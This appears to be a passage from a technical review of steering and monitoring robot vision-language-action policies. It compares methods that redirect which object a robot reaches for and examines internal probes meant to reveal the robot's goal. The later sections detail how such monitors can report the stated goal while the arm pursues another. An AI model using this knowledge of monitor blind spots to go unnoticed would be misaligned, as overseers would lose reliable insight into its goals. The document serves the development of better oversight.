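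The averages may slightly overstate how well PSG works. Without the five tasks where the moved object stands at the suite's other training place, reaches rise from 14.0 to 46.4 percent. Zhang and colleagues also chose *a* and *b* on tasks that overlap with the test. The gains are still large on runs that share neither a task nor a starting arrangement with the runs used to choose them, with reaches rising from 18.2 to 42.5 percent and success from 13.9 to 28.2 percent.

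The exact value of *a* does not matter much. In a separate set of 200 runs, the released policy reached the object 42 times and PSG reached it 105 times. With *a* = 1, the number was 98. Removing only the direct route raised the number from 42 to 75, and strengthening only the image route raised it to 89.

PSG doesn't help π0.5 reach the BBQ sauce when the bottle has moved 22 cm. The sauce's name doesn't draw the model's attention to the right bottle, so the image route's contribution has no reliable direction toward it, and multiplying that contribution by five doesn't fix this. When the sauce has moved only 12 cm, PSG raises reaches from 50 to 100 percent, perhaps because the arm can correct its path once it is close. PSG also failed in π0, where object names don't direct attention to moved objects either, with 6 reaches in 500 runs and no completed tasks.

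The contribution can be too weak even when it points the right way. For objects in LIBERO-Goal that had moved more than 30 cm, PSG raised the rate of reaching the object from 24 to 50 percent. When the researchers substituted a push in the object's true direction, the rate rose to 81 percent. Success stayed at 18 percent, so reaching the object was only part of the difficulty.

With PSG, average success on the original LIBERO tasks falls from 96.7 to 95.2 percent. PSG also takes more computation. The backbone processes the images and instruction twice for each chunk of movement, and the action expert runs 30 times instead of 10. Each chunk takes about 0.25 seconds instead of 0.16.

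PSG also assumes that image tokens receive information from the instruction. In MolmoAct2 they can't, so $v_g$ would be exactly zero, and subtracting $v_d$ would remove the text tokens that hold the target's location. I expect the method would make such a policy worse, but nobody has tried it.

### Strengthening the whole instruction

Counterfactual Action Guidance (CAG), the remedy in *When Vision Overrides Language*, treats the instruction as a single influence. The policy predicts a movement with the instruction and another without it, and CAG exaggerates the difference:

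$$a_{\text{CAG}} = a_{\text{without}} + \omega\,(a_{\text{with}} - a_{\text{without}})$$

With ω = 1, this is the ordinary policy. The paper uses ω = 1.5 for π0 and π0.5 and 3.0 for OpenVLA-OFT, which depends more on the scene. Larger values weaken the scene's influence further but make the movements less accurate. CAG works on the movements the model outputs, so it applies to almost any architecture.

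The movement without an instruction can come from the same policy with an empty prompt, or from a separate model trained to act from images alone. The separate model works better but nearly doubles the memory needed. The table gives π0.5's results on LIBERO-CF, in percent.

| Version of π0.5 | Touches requested object | Touches original object | Completes requested task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 30.8 | 65.6 | 13.2 |
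| With CAG, empty prompt | 40.5 | 59.8 | 16.8 |
| With CAG, separate model | 46.3 | 52.2 | 21.7 |

In tests on a real robot arm, the version with the separate model raised the share of runs in which the gripper touched the requested object by an average of 9.4 percentage points, and task success by 17.2 points. The tests included requests for one of three identical cups, identified by its position, and for objects that were absent from fine-tuning.

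The method suits the scene shortcut, because there the instruction pulls toward the right object and the scene pulls away from it. It suits the instruction shortcut less well. In the banana example, if the two routes' contributions simply add up, the velocity without any instruction is −4 − 0.6 + 2.5 = −2.1. The instruction as a whole then contributes −1.9, because the remembered place outweighs the fruit's current position. Applying the CAG formula with ω = 1.5 to these velocities gives

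$$-2.1 + 1.5\,(-1.9) = -4.95$$

and the arm goes to the wrong place faster than before.

Zhang and colleagues found both outcomes with the empty-prompt version of CAG. When the orange juice had moved, CAG raised the rate of reaching it from 28 to 94 percent. When the alphabet soup had moved, CAG lowered the rate from 42 to 10 percent, and the gripper mostly closed on the butter, which stood in the soup's old place. Their overall comparison is below, in percent.

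| Version of π0.5 | Reaches moved objects, three suites | Completes original LIBERO tasks | Reaches requested object, LIBERO-CF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 62.6 | 96.7 | 17.7 |
| With CAG, empty prompt | 61.1 | 87.7 | 24.7 |
| With PSG | 76.5 | 95.2 | 30.9 |

The last column again shows CAG helping with new requests in familiar scenes. The numbers are lower than in the earlier table because this comparison leaves out the long tasks and scores only where the gripper first closes. CAG with the separate model reached 30.7 percent, about the same as PSG. Much of CAG's loss on the original tasks comes from LIBERO-Long, where success fell from 92.4 to 73.0 percent.

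### Turning up a concept

Other methods leave the routes alone and edit the states that pass along them. In Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, the target is the feedforward step, the part of each layer that processes every token separately after attention. Its output is a sum of fixed vectors $w_i$, each weighted by the activity $f_i$ of one neuron:

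$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \sum_i f_i(x)\, w_i$$

The researchers interpreted each neuron by looking up the vocabulary entries most strongly associated with its vector. They grouped neurons whose vectors were associated with words such as "slow" or "up", then held a whole group's activity at a fixed value while the policy ran.

In OpenVLA on LIBERO-Long, turning up "fast" neurons produced about 28 percent more gripper movement on average than turning up "slow" neurons. On a UR5 arm running π0-FAST, the "low" neurons lowered the path the arm took while carrying a toy penguin. The "slow" neurons reduced the predicted speed, but the robot did not carry out those slower movements. Turning up "high" and "fast" neurons made little difference. All of these edits change how the arm moves, and Häon and colleagues did not test whether the method could change the arm's target.

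Later tests of the same technique on object choice had mixed results. In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), a fine-tuned π0.5 received the instruction "Approach the chips" with red and yellow chips in view. Turning up neurons for "red" or "yellow" did not consistently move the robot toward that colour, and the results overlapped with those for random vectors. Naming the colour in the instruction worked better. The other test, which used household objects, showed a clear effect in one of two cases.

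### Shifting every token

That other test comes from Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, a paper accepted at ICML 2026, where it served as a comparison for their own method. They first train a linear probe, which they call an observer, to predict a property of the robot's behaviour from the average *x* of all the backbone's tokens at one layer. If the prediction $\hat\xi = W^\top x + b$ falls below a chosen minimum, the controller adds the smallest vector that brings it up to that minimum:

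$$u = (\xi_{\min} - \hat\xi)\,\frac{W}{\lVert W\rVert^2}$$

With *W* = (3, 4), a prediction of −1 and a minimum of 1.5, the vector is 2.5 × (3, 4)/25 = (0.3, 0.4). Multiplying it by *W* gives 0.9 + 1.6 = 2.5, the gap between the prediction and the minimum. The controller adds this vector to every token, both image patches and words, and slows π0.5 by only about 1 percent.

The researchers tested both how the arm moves and what it picks up. The table gives the percentage of runs with the desired behaviour. The wine bottle task had 100 simulated runs per method, and each of the other tasks had 50 runs on a real arm.

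| Desired behaviour | π0.5 | Changed prompt | Häon's neurons | Observer and controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp the wine bottle by its base | 28 | 40 | 3 | 73 |
| Grasp the coffee mug by its handle | 14 | 46 | 38 | 74 |
| Take the banana, not the metal fork | 52 | 40 | 64 | 100 |
| Take the glass bowl, not the plastic one | 48 | 62 | 94 | 100 |

The last two rows are strong evidence that an internal edit can determine which object a real robot takes. But the unedited policy split its choices almost evenly, so the edit didn't have to overcome a clear preference. We don't know whether it would override an instruction to fetch the fork. The observer may also have learned something other than the object's identity. If the banana usually lay on the same side of the table in the training runs, the vector could mean "go to that side". Swapping the two objects would test this.

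The method applies the same vector to every token, so its success doesn't show whether π0.5 keeps its goal in the image tokens or the word tokens. The method may also transfer less easily to other policies. The ICML abstract reports that a linear probe separates action-related features in OpenVLA poorly, although the revised paper reports predictive information there.

### Filtering the action expert

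*Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (Miao, Kim and colleagues, 2026) acts later, on the action expert's states as it runs. The policy first attempts a task 15 times. COAST then finds the directions in which the expert's states vary in successful runs and the directions in which they vary in failed ones.

It represents each group of runs by a matrix called a conceptor, which gives every direction a weight between 0 and 1, close to 1 where the states vary a lot. The filter combines the success conceptor $C^{+}$ with the reverse of the failure conceptor $C^{-}$:

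$$C = \left[(C^{+})^{-1} + (I - C^{-})^{-1} - I\right]^{-1}, \qquad h' = \left[(1-\beta)I + \beta C\right]h$$

For example, a direction with weight 0.9 in successes and 0.1 in failures gets a combined weight of 1/(1/0.9 + 1/0.9 − 1), or about 0.82. A direction with weight 0.9 in both gets about 0.10. With β = 0.5, the filter keeps 91 percent of the state along the first direction and 55 percent along the second.

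On LIBERO-10 this raised π0.5's success rate from 43 to 80 percent. The starting rate is low because Miao and colleagues used the model from an early stage of fine-tuning, which gave them enough failures to learn from. They fitted and tested the filter on the same task, and never tried to make the arm fetch something else. The higher success rate could come from better grasping, choosing the right object more often, or both.

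The filter's position suggests that it mostly affects execution. Swann and colleagues found that the backbone has already combined the instruction with the layout before the expert receives it, so a filter on the expert can do little if the backbone selected the wrong object. Filters fitted on one task also often helped on another, which would be odd if each filter stored a particular target. The sizes of these transfer effects are doubtful, though, because the paper reports a gain of 80 percentage points on a task whose success rate was already 60 percent in its main results.

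An edit can also come later, at the model's output. *Steering Autoregressive Vision-Language-Action Policies via Action Token Intervention* (2026) replaces a second of π0-FAST's output tokens with tokens that move the arm toward a chosen block, including in trials where the policy had misunderstood the instruction. This can change what the arm picks up, but someone has to supply the direction of movement.

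### A robot test of edits to chosen tokens

Nobody has tried the reference vectors from VLMs on a robot. The closest experiment is in *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026). Two objects stand at opposite ends of a table, and the instruction names one of them. The researchers change a few features inside the model, MolmoAct2, and check whether its first predicted movement goes toward the other object.

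To find the features, they train a network to rebuild each token's state *x* from a small number of parts:

$$\hat{x} = \sum_g z_g D_g$$

In a sparse autoencoder, the usual tool for this, each $z_g$ is a single number and each $D_g$ is a single direction. The block version used here gives each feature three numbers and three directions, so one feature can represent something like a position in space. The researchers search for small sets of features that redirect the arm in some scenes when edited, then test the same sets in 52 new comparisons. The table shows how much of a full activation patch's effect the edits reproduce.

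| Tokens edited | Layer | Block features needed | Share of patching effect | Share with a sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The object's name | 3 | 2.2 | 83.8% | 81.9% |
| 63 tokens from the external camera | 7 | 20.4 | 84.6% | 97.3% |
| The readout token before the action | 23 | 1.0 | 99.7% | 98.2% |

All three edits redirect the predicted movement without changing the camera images or the written instruction. Editing the image tokens differs from adding a reference mark, because MolmoAct2's image tokens can't indicate which object the user wants. That edit must work by changing which object the model perceives at each location, as if the banana now looked like the apple. The predictions cover only the first chunk of movement, and we don't know whether the arm would complete the grasp.

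### Where an edit has to land

The layers in that table fit what Swann and colleagues found by patching MolmoAct2. By layer 20, other text tokens already hold the target's location, so changing only the target's name there would probably leave the old location in place, and the arm would still move toward it. Editing the image tokens at that layer would also be too late, because the text tokens already have the relevant information from them.

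In π0.5, the image tokens can also preserve the goal after an edit to the words. Editing the image tokens can work at deeper layers in π0.5 than in MolmoAct2, since the action expert reads them directly, but the edit should take effect by layers 14 to 16, where most of the relevant reading happens. A change after layer 16 would probably do little. This is inferred from patching and from training with restricted connections, and no one has tested it by making the same edit at different layers.

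Several of the successful edits were also made where no strong goal opposed the new one. Grant and colleagues restored a task after replacing the instruction with filler, and the banana and the fork were equally likely choices before the edit. To change tasks partway through a run, Li blended text latents using a formula that subtracted one task and added the other. Removing the old goal may matter as much as supplying the new one, as it does in PSG.

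A demanding test would instruct π0.5 to pick up the apple while adding a reference vector to the banana's image tokens before layer 14, with both fruits away from their positions in training. If the arm goes to the banana, the vector can override the instruction. If it does so only when the action tokens are blocked from attending to the instruction, they normally still get the goal of picking up the apple directly from it.

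## Monitoring which goal the robot is pursuing

To correct a wrong goal, someone first has to notice it, ideally before the gripper closes. A monitor could help by reading the policy's internal states while the robot works, but its warnings depend on which goal it decodes from them.

Suppose the robot has always fetched the alphabet soup in one LIBERO-Object scene, and the instruction now asks for the butter. A probe on the text tokens outputs "butter", but the arm goes to the soup. The stated goal is the one given in the instruction, the butter. The encoded goal is whatever a probe can decode from particular tokens at a particular layer, here also the butter. The governing goal is what determines the movement, here the soup or the place where it stands.

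The probe correctly identifies the encoded goal, but it does not warn the operator. It may only be recovering a word in the instruction, which would give it the same weakness as the probes in *Encoded but Not in Control*.

It is unclear here even which goal is controlling the arm, because the butter and the soup were in the same place in training. The scene shortcut and the instruction shortcut would therefore both send the arm to the soup.

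"Goal" here means the object or place a short movement is aimed at. None of the cited studies shows that these methods can find longer-term objectives.

### When the probe and the arm disagree

In *Decodable Targets but Incorrect Actions*, An and Ha (2026) measured a case much like the butter and the soup. They trained GR00T N1.7 to put a red, a green and a blue cube into a box in five of the six possible orders. The only training order that began with red continued with blue. They then asked for the sixth order, red, green, blue. After 10,000 training updates, the policy succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. In 13 others, it put the blue cube in second.

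An and Ha saved 19 moments from a separate set of runs, each just after the red cube had gone in. They trained a probe on the familiar orders to predict the second cube's colour from the token for "second". The probe was right for all 19 requests for green, both at the end of the backbone and after the small adapter that follows it, including five runs in which the arm took the blue cube. When they changed the request to blue, the probe was right for only 14 of 19, so its perfect score on green may partly reflect a bias toward predicting green.

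An and Ha trained another probe on the action tokens, which are closer to the movement, but this did not solve the problem. They trained it on moments after a green or blue cube had gone in first. At the last layer, it was 97.5 percent accurate on held-out layouts of that kind, but after a red cube it recognized only 8 of 19 requests for green. A monitor that raised an alarm whenever this probe did not output "green" would have caught five of the seven failed runs but also interrupted six of the twelve successful ones.

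*STAGE* (2026) reports a similar gap in OpenVLA. The requested target could be decoded at layer 16, but replacing that layer's states with those from a run with a different target moved the action toward that run's action in only 37 of 100 examples. *STAGE* calls this a preliminary check.

### Where to read in π0.5 and MolmoAct2

A probe for the target's location would be more useful than one for its name, because the instruction already gives the name. The patching results in *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* suggest where to attach the probe.

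In π0.5, both image and text tokens carry the target's location, and the action expert reads most of the relevant information at layers 14 to 16. A monitor should read the two groups of tokens separately at those layers, because the image route can guide the arm to an object that has moved while the direct route from the text tokens supplies a memorized location. For example, if the image tokens indicate the butter's current position and the text tokens indicate its old one, that disagreement would be a reason to stop the arm.

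In MolmoAct2, the monitor should read text positions, because image tokens cannot attend to the instruction. Around layer 18, it would need to read the few text positions that together encode the target's location. By layers 22 and 23, the readout token before the action is the most convenient choice, because it is a single vector that always serves the same role. A probe on the object's name in the early layers would mostly recover what the instruction asked for.

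These recommendations are design inferences, and none of the studies cited here tests a monitor built this way. The patches also cover only the first moment of an episode. Later, the hand may hide the object or the wrist camera may show little else, and the best place to read the goal could change.

Attention might also help a monitor follow a task with several steps. Shi and colleagues found that π0.5's attention on LIBERO-10 moves from the object of the first subgoal to the object of the second. But closing π0.5's direct route sent the arm to moved objects far more often while the action tokens' attention to those objects barely changed, so a monitor using attention alone would have missed the effect.

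### The easiest tokens to decode

*Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle* (Xu, 2026) tested how well probes on seven VLAs could predict twelve properties of objects, such as material, mass and category, from the tokens for the object's name, the image tokens of each camera, or the action tokens. Averaged over the models, the name tokens worked best for ten of the twelve properties, and the action tokens worked worst for eight. From the name tokens, accuracy was 41 percentage points above chance for category and 19 for mass.

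The name tokens had an advantage in this comparison. Every instruction named the object, and the language model GPT-4.1 had assigned the labels from the objects' names alone. A probe could therefore learn that a banana is food without using the picture.

Xu studied properties of objects, not goals, but the same advantage would affect a goal monitor. The word "butter" makes the requested object easy to decode from the text, whatever the arm is about to do. A developer who chooses the tokens with the highest probe accuracy could therefore end up monitoring the stated goal rather than the goal the robot is pursuing.

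### Accurate probes that miss a controlled change

*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* distinguishes three properties a signal inside a model can have. It is weakly decodable if a probe can predict it on ordinary data. It is strongly decodable if the same probe, without retraining, still predicts it correctly after a controlled change to the input. It is steerable if changing it inside the model changes the action as a real change would.

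Kim, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Natural State-Prediction Accuracy Can Hide Weak Controlled Responsiveness in VLA Readouts*, show how much the first two can differ. They trained linear probes on the image tokens of SmolVLA and OpenVLA to predict how far a simulated drawer was open or how far a faucet had turned. The training data came from 24 starting arrangements per task. For the controlled test, they combined four robot poses with six drawer or faucet positions in each of 12 new scenes, so that they could change the object's position while keeping the robot's pose fixed.

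They measured how much the prediction $\hat q$ changed between the two end positions, compared with the true change in *q*:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{\hat q_{6} - \hat q_{1}}{q_{6} - q_{1}}$$

A probe that follows the drawer correctly has a gain of 1, and one that ignores it has a gain of 0.

| Object | Model | Average error, ordinary runs | Average error, controlled test | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
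| Drawer | SmolVLA | 5.6 mm | 74.2 mm | 0.18 |
| Drawer | OpenVLA | 3.9 mm | 75.9 mm | 0.15 |
| Faucet | SmolVLA | 0.08 rad | 0.67 rad | 0.02 |
| Faucet | OpenVLA | 0.06 rad | 0.65 rad | 0.05 |

With a gain of 0.18, the probe's prediction changes by about 29 mm when the drawer opens by 160 mm. In ordinary runs the drawer opens as the hand pulls back, and Kim and colleagues found that time and the robot's pose alone predict the drawer's position accurately. The probes may have relied on these cues. They may also have predicted poorly because an open drawer with the hand elsewhere was an unfamiliar combination. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

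The pattern did not hold for predicting a mug's position. The error was already 128 mm in ordinary runs, so those runs did not give a misleading impression of high accuracy. Training on controlled images made the drawer and faucet probes more accurate in the controlled test but less accurate in ordinary runs.

These probes read the state of an object, but a probe for the robot's goal could fail in the same way. If it is trained only on successful runs in familiar scenes, it can predict "soup" from the scene or from an arm already moving toward the soup. It would then seem accurate on those runs but give the wrong goal when someone asked for the butter.

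A more accurate probe reading also doesn't guarantee better behaviour. When Kim and colleagues changed the robot's pose in a separate experiment, a probe's average error fell from 38.8 to 30.7 mm, but the policy's successes also fell, from 106 to 52 out of 128.

### Monitors that run alongside the robot

In *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) built a live display of what probes decode from OpenVLA. Some of the decoded labels describe objects, such as whether the bowl is on the plate, and others describe the action, including which object the arm should move towards next. The probes were over 90 percent accurate at most of the 33 layers. The system passed their outputs to a separate program that reasons with them.

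The accuracy is hard to interpret. Lu and colleagues kept any label that was true in at least 1 percent of frames and did not balance the classes, so a probe that always answers "false" could score up to 99 percent on the rarest labels. The data came from five successful runs of each LIBERO-Spatial task, in which the robot always puts a bowl on a plate. The stated goal matched the goal the robot was pursuing in every run, so the test could not show which one the probe had learned. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the lack of variety made the probes' task easier.

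*ProbeAct* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) goes further and uses a probe to correct OpenVLA-OFT. The probe is a small network that estimates the positions of the task's objects from the image tokens at layer 8. The system compares these positions with the movements of the hand and gripper to detect empty grasps, drops and bad placements. After one failure, it backs the arm off and lets the policy try again. If the arm fails in the same area, the system adds a zone there that the arm must avoid.

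ProbeAct's corrections raised the success rate from 69.6 to 74.1 percent on LIBERO-plus, a benchmark that varies conditions such as the camera angle and the robot's starting pose. The corrections can also cause failures. On one part of the benchmark, ProbeAct completed 151 tasks that the policy had failed without correction but, judging from the published counts, presumably failed 73 others that the uncorrected policy had completed.

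ProbeAct also shows why a monitor should preserve the layout of the image tokens. Its probe explained 96.8 percent of the variation in object positions when given the tokens as a coarse grid, but 92.6 percent when given their average. For text tokens, the figure rose from 86.9 percent at layer 8 to 92.1 percent at layer 20, as one would expect if they collect locations from the image.

In failed runs with changed layouts, the gripper first closed 34.9 cm from the target on average, while the probe's estimate was only 10 to 12 cm off. The model had therefore encoded the object's location more accurately than the robot's movement suggested. But the estimate's error was about three times as large as in successful runs, and too large for a grasp. ProbeAct also has no check for a clean grasp of the wrong object, so it might not detect that error.

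*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* monitors how much of the task remains. A probe on π0.5 estimates the remaining share $\hat\tau$, and the detector compares it with the usual schedule:

$$V(t) = \hat\tau - \left(1 - \frac{t}{T}\right)$$

Here *t* is the time so far and *T* is the usual duration. If 60 percent of the usual time has passed and the probe estimates that 70 percent of the task remains, *V* is 0.3. The detector raises an alarm when *V* passes a threshold. In tests with noise, blur, colour shifts or objects blocking the camera, it ranked a disturbed run above an ordinary one 96 percent of the time, compared with 89 percent for the better of two competing detectors trained on other kinds of disturbance.

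This detector would probably not notice a robot pursuing the wrong goal. Its probe explains 95 percent of the variation in progress on ordinary runs, but the probe's output hardly changes when the instruction names a different fruit. A robot that went for the pear when asked for the peach, as this policy did, would seem to be making normal progress.

The researchers then retrained the probe at a deeper layer on recordings paired with the wrong fruit's name and labelled as making no progress. The new probe responded to the mismatch, but it explained only 33 percent of the variation on ordinary runs. It comes closest of the probes described here to comparing the request with what the arm is doing, but the researchers did not test it as an alarm for wrong-object runs. They could not steer progress either. Adding a change in progress at the first layer did not alter the readings of probes at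 later layers or move the actions ahead in the task.

### Checks for a goal monitor

To test a monitor, developers should change the request while keeping the image the same. A monitor that only recognizes the scene will fail because its output won't change. One that only detects the word "butter" in the request would pass, so developers should also move the butter and check whether the predicted location moves with it.

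The monitor's output must then match what the arm does, even when the arm does the wrong thing. A monitor that always located the moved object would pass the second check but misidentify π0.5's destination in most of the swap tests in Zhang and colleagues' *Seeing Is Not Reaching*.

| Probe or monitor | Follows a changed request? | Follows a changed scene? | Compared with failed runs? |
|---|---|---|---|
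| Lu and colleagues' probes | Not tested | Not tested | No |
| ProbeAct | Not tested with another target | Yes, but less accurately in failed runs | Yes, for missed grasps |
| Progress probe, original | No | Not tested with moved objects | Yes, with disturbed images |
| Progress probe, retrained | Yes | Not tested with moved objects | No |
| An and Ha's probe on "second" | In 33 of 38 cases | Not tested on new layouts | Yes, and it missed all five wrong choices |

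A full test would include many runs in which the arm goes to the wrong object, and would count missed errors and false alarms separately. It should also include a simple baseline that uses only the planned movement and picks the object nearest to where the hand is heading. π0.5 plans 50 actions at a time, so this baseline might detect early enough that the arm is heading for the soup. Reading the model's internal states is useful only if it gives an earlier or more reliable warning than the baseline.
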